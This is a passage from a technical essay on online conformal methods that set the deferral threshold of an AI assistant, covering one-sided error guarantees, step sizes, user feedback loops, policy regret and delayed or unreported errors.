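The online rule guarantees the error target only on average over the tasks so far. It need not reach a stable point, and it may end up deferring everything. Its guarantee is therefore consistent with Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof that strong feedback can make it impossible to guarantee both the error target and a useful prediction at a stable point. The stepwise method of Li and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for each threshold it uses, but it requires a limit on people's response.

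### Why the guarantee has only one side

The original guarantee also prevents the error rate from staying too low. Wang and Simeone (2026) state the assumption behind this in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*. A set that contains every possible answer is never wrong, and an empty set always is, so the method can push the error rate in either direction. Deferring everything likewise prevents all errors, but deferral has no equivalent of the empty set. If a system already acts on every task and is right 99 percent of the time, lowering λ further cannot make it err more.

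While the error rate stays below the target, λ keeps falling. With errors on 1 percent of questions, it falls by an average of 0.0004 per question and could reach −4 after 10,000 questions. If hard disputes then raised the error rate to 25 percent, the assistant would answer about 2,000 more questions, about 500 of them wrongly, before λ returned to 0 and deferral could begin.

The operator can avoid this by never letting λ fall below 0. The upper bound still holds, since this floor can only raise λ. The bound now also applies to any stretch of questions, wherever it begins, so the number of errors in a stretch can exceed 5 percent of its questions by at most 1.0095 ÷ 0.01, or about 101.

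Deferring does not always prevent errors immediately. A robot that becomes cautious may need several steps to get out of someone's way, and an assistant that has opened the wrong contract may make further errors before staff correct it. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume only that a sufficiently cautious setting brings the average loss down to the target within K steps. This adds at most K errors to the bound. If a mistake causes losses that no amount of caution can stop, no such K exists and the guarantee does not apply.

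### Averages and step sizes

Large steps give the tightest bound on errors. With η = 1 and a starting threshold of 0, the number of errors never exceeds 5 percent of the number of tasks by more than 1.95. But each error then raises λ by 0.95, so the assistant defers nearly everything for a while, including questions it would have answered correctly. Qiao and colleagues point out that a method can meet the long-run guarantee and still return useless sets, containing either every answer or none, on a lasting share of tasks.

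Adjusting the threshold in small steps keeps it steadier but makes it slower to react. In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot crossed an area among pedestrians whose paths came from real recordings. The robot avoided collisions when the threshold's step size was large enough, but hit people when it was close to zero.

A correct average also does not ensure that the risk is right for any particular task. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) note that long-run coverage does not determine the probability of an error in a given round, and they add a separate correction for that probability before using it to choose actions.

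### Where the threshold settles

With small steps, λ rises while the system makes errors on more than 5 percent of all tasks on average, and falls while it makes fewer. If people respond quickly, the relevant error rate is r(λ, λ), the rate on the inputs people send when the threshold is λ. A stable threshold therefore attracts λ only if this rate falls as λ rises. Otherwise, a threshold slightly too high leads to more errors, which raise it further.

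This condition is the same as T′ < 1, where T′ is the slope of the recalibration map. The slope of r(λ, λ) is

∂r/∂a + ∂r/∂b = ∂r/∂b × (1 − T′),

and ∂r/∂b is negative, because more deferral reduces errors on fixed tasks. Full recalibration also requires T′ to be above −1. The online rule does not, because it moves only a little before new tasks show the effect.

In the running example, the slope T′ at λ = 0.5 is −1.5 when k = −0.3 and 1.5 when k = 0.3. The table shows what the rule does with η = 0.01 if people respond immediately and there is no randomness.

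| k | Starting λ | λ settles at | Tasks until within 0.01 | Final errors as share of all tasks | Final errors as share of tasks acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1,400 | 5% | 10% |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.667 | 7,200 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0 | 2,500 | 1% | 1% |

With k = −0.3, the online rule settles at 0.5 from either of the thresholds that full recalibration alternated between. If λ starts at 0, however, it can reach 0.49 only after 49 more errors than the target allows.

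With k = 0.3, the online rule moves the threshold away from 0.5, just as full recalibration did. The starting threshold again determines where it ends up, and both outcomes satisfy the guarantee.

At λ = 0.667 with a step size of η = 0.01, chance errors make the threshold fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so λ eventually falls below 0.5 and then continues down to 0. This takes roughly tens of thousands of tasks, but with η = 0.001 it would take roughly two billion. A small step size, which seems careful, can therefore keep the system at the worse threshold almost permanently.

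### Low regret on the wrong inputs

Theorists usually judge an online method by its regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The threshold rule does not ensure low regret. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) show that, for updates of this kind, an average error signal of zero neither implies low regret nor follows from it. For example, a setting that keeps jumping across the best value can have an average signal of zero without ever being close to it.

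A method with low regret may still be using the wrong threshold. Suppose an error costs 20/3 times as much as a deferral. At λ = 0.667 with k = 0.3, the system gets 15 percent of the tasks it acts on wrong, so acting costs as much as deferring on average. Any other threshold would also have cost one deferral per task on the tasks that arrived, so the regret is zero. But if the operator had used λ = 0 from the start, people would have sent easier tasks and the cost would have been only 0.067 deferrals per task.

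*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) identified this problem. Ordinary regret compares the learner with an impossible alternative, in which the learner makes different choices but the world still reacts to the original ones. A learner can therefore achieve low regret by repeating an action that makes every alternative look equally bad. The paper proposed policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss from a fixed choice if the world had reacted to that choice. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same idea for opponents who remember a limited number of rounds. In that setting, each fixed policy eventually produces its own constant response, much as each threshold λ produces its own inputs D(λ).

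The distinction affects a method designed for deferral. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a language model that either answers or replies "I don't know" and learns only from users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. Users may choose their questions in response to earlier answers. The method gives every candidate threshold a weight, draws one threshold at random for each question and reduces the weights of those that do badly. One reaction can provide information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.91 and the user marks the answer wrong, every threshold below 0.91 would have led to the same wrong answer.

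Lee and colleagues proved that low regret keeps the error rate among answered questions close to its target. Their tests included conversations between two AI agents. The error guarantee still holds when users react to the threshold, because it concerns the questions that actually arrived. Low regret is weaker evidence that the model abstains no more than necessary, since a different threshold might have led users to ask questions on which it could have abstained less.

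No method can guarantee low policy regret if people never forget. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the learner's first choice determines its losses forever, much as one month of excessive deferral can permanently drive away customers. But if people respond only to the last m rounds, a learner can try each choice for more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss. For a fixed list of choices, policy regret after T rounds then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Ignoring constants, policy regret is 10,000 after a million rounds, and ordinary regret is 1,000.

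An operator who wants to find the best threshold therefore has to change it less often than after every error. If customers take three months to adjust, the telephone company can test only four thresholds a year on the same customers.

### Late responses and late news of errors

The rule stops the oscillation at k = −0.3 only if changes in λ affect the tasks soon enough. If customers respond to last week's threshold, λ may move well past 0.5 before the tasks change, then overshoot in the other direction. The delay at which the swings stop shrinking depends on the step size. The next table gives this delay for the running example with k = −0.3.

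| What is late | Longest delay with η = 0.01 | Longest delay with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| People's response to λ | 2,060 tasks | 20,600 tasks |
| News of the system's errors | 630 tasks | 6,300 tasks |

A company receiving 500 questions a day would reach these limits after about four days and just over one day with the larger step size, or after 41 and 13 days with the smaller one. Late news of errors is more harmful here than a late response from people, because it delays everything the rule responds to. When only people's response is late, the rule still responds to the immediate effect of deferring more tasks.

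If the steps are small, a delay in people's response cannot sustain an oscillation near a stable threshold with T′ between −1 and 1. In this example, oscillations also always die out if people start adjusting immediately and close a fixed share of the remaining gap with each task.

The long-run guarantee holds even during an oscillation, as long as errors are reported promptly. But whenever λ climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 with η = 0.01, the system has made 60 more errors during the climb than the target allows. Customers who ask questions during the climb have a much higher risk of getting a wrong answer than the long-run average.

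Delayed feedback about errors also weakens the guarantee itself, a problem Gibbs and Candès left open. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version that in effect runs several sequences. With a delay of five tasks, the setting for task 6 depends on the outcome of task 1, the setting for task 7 on the outcome of task 2, and so on. The usual bound on excess errors applies to each sequence separately, so the total permitted is the sum across all of them.

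Wang and Simeone instead analyse a single threshold that moves whenever news of an error arrives. If news can arrive up to d tasks late, this adds at most about d errors to the bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also finds that the part of the bound due to the last updates grows in proportion to the delay. For the billing assistant and a delay of 500 tasks, the bound is about 500 excess errors, compared with about 8,500 for separate sequences. Over 10,000 questions, 500 excess errors would still add 5 percentage points to the error rate, which is as large as the target.

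### Errors that never reach the rule

An error that nobody reports lowers λ, just as a correct reply does. As with full recalibration, the actual error rate can then stay above the target no matter how many tasks the system completes.

Random checks can correct for undiscovered errors. Suppose staff check each reply with a probability of 10 percent and find every error in the replies they check. If the operator counts each discovered error as ten, the total is right on average. The guarantee then holds on average over the random choice of replies. However, with a step size of η = 0.01, each discovered error raises the threshold λ by almost 0.1, so the operator needs a smaller step size.

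Wang and Simeone combine this weighting with delayed outcomes and a limit on how many cases staff can follow at once. If staff stop following a case, its outcome can't be used, even if it later becomes known. They prove that the excess error rate can shrink as quickly when staff follow only a few cases as when they follow every case. The number required is on the order of the logarithm of T/d, where T is the number of tasks and d is the longest delay. With 100,000 tasks and a delay of up to 500, that logarithm is about 5, whereas following everything could mean tracking 501 cases at once.

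Even complete records of the system's errors do not show what would have happened if it had acted on the tasks it deferred. Qiao and colleagues studied this problem in systems that choose among several actions and see only the outcome of the one they choose. In one of their examples, where the chance of choosing an action could be as low as one in a thousand, prediction sets meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained only about 42 percent of those that one of the actions would have produced. Their remedy gives more weight to the outcomes of rarely chosen actions, but it requires every action to have some minimum probability of being chosen.

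A strict threshold violates that requirement, because the system never acts when its confidence is below λ. This does not matter if the company only needs to know whether a deferred draft was right. But to learn whether the customer would have called again, the company has to let the assistant answer a random sample of these low-confidence questions.
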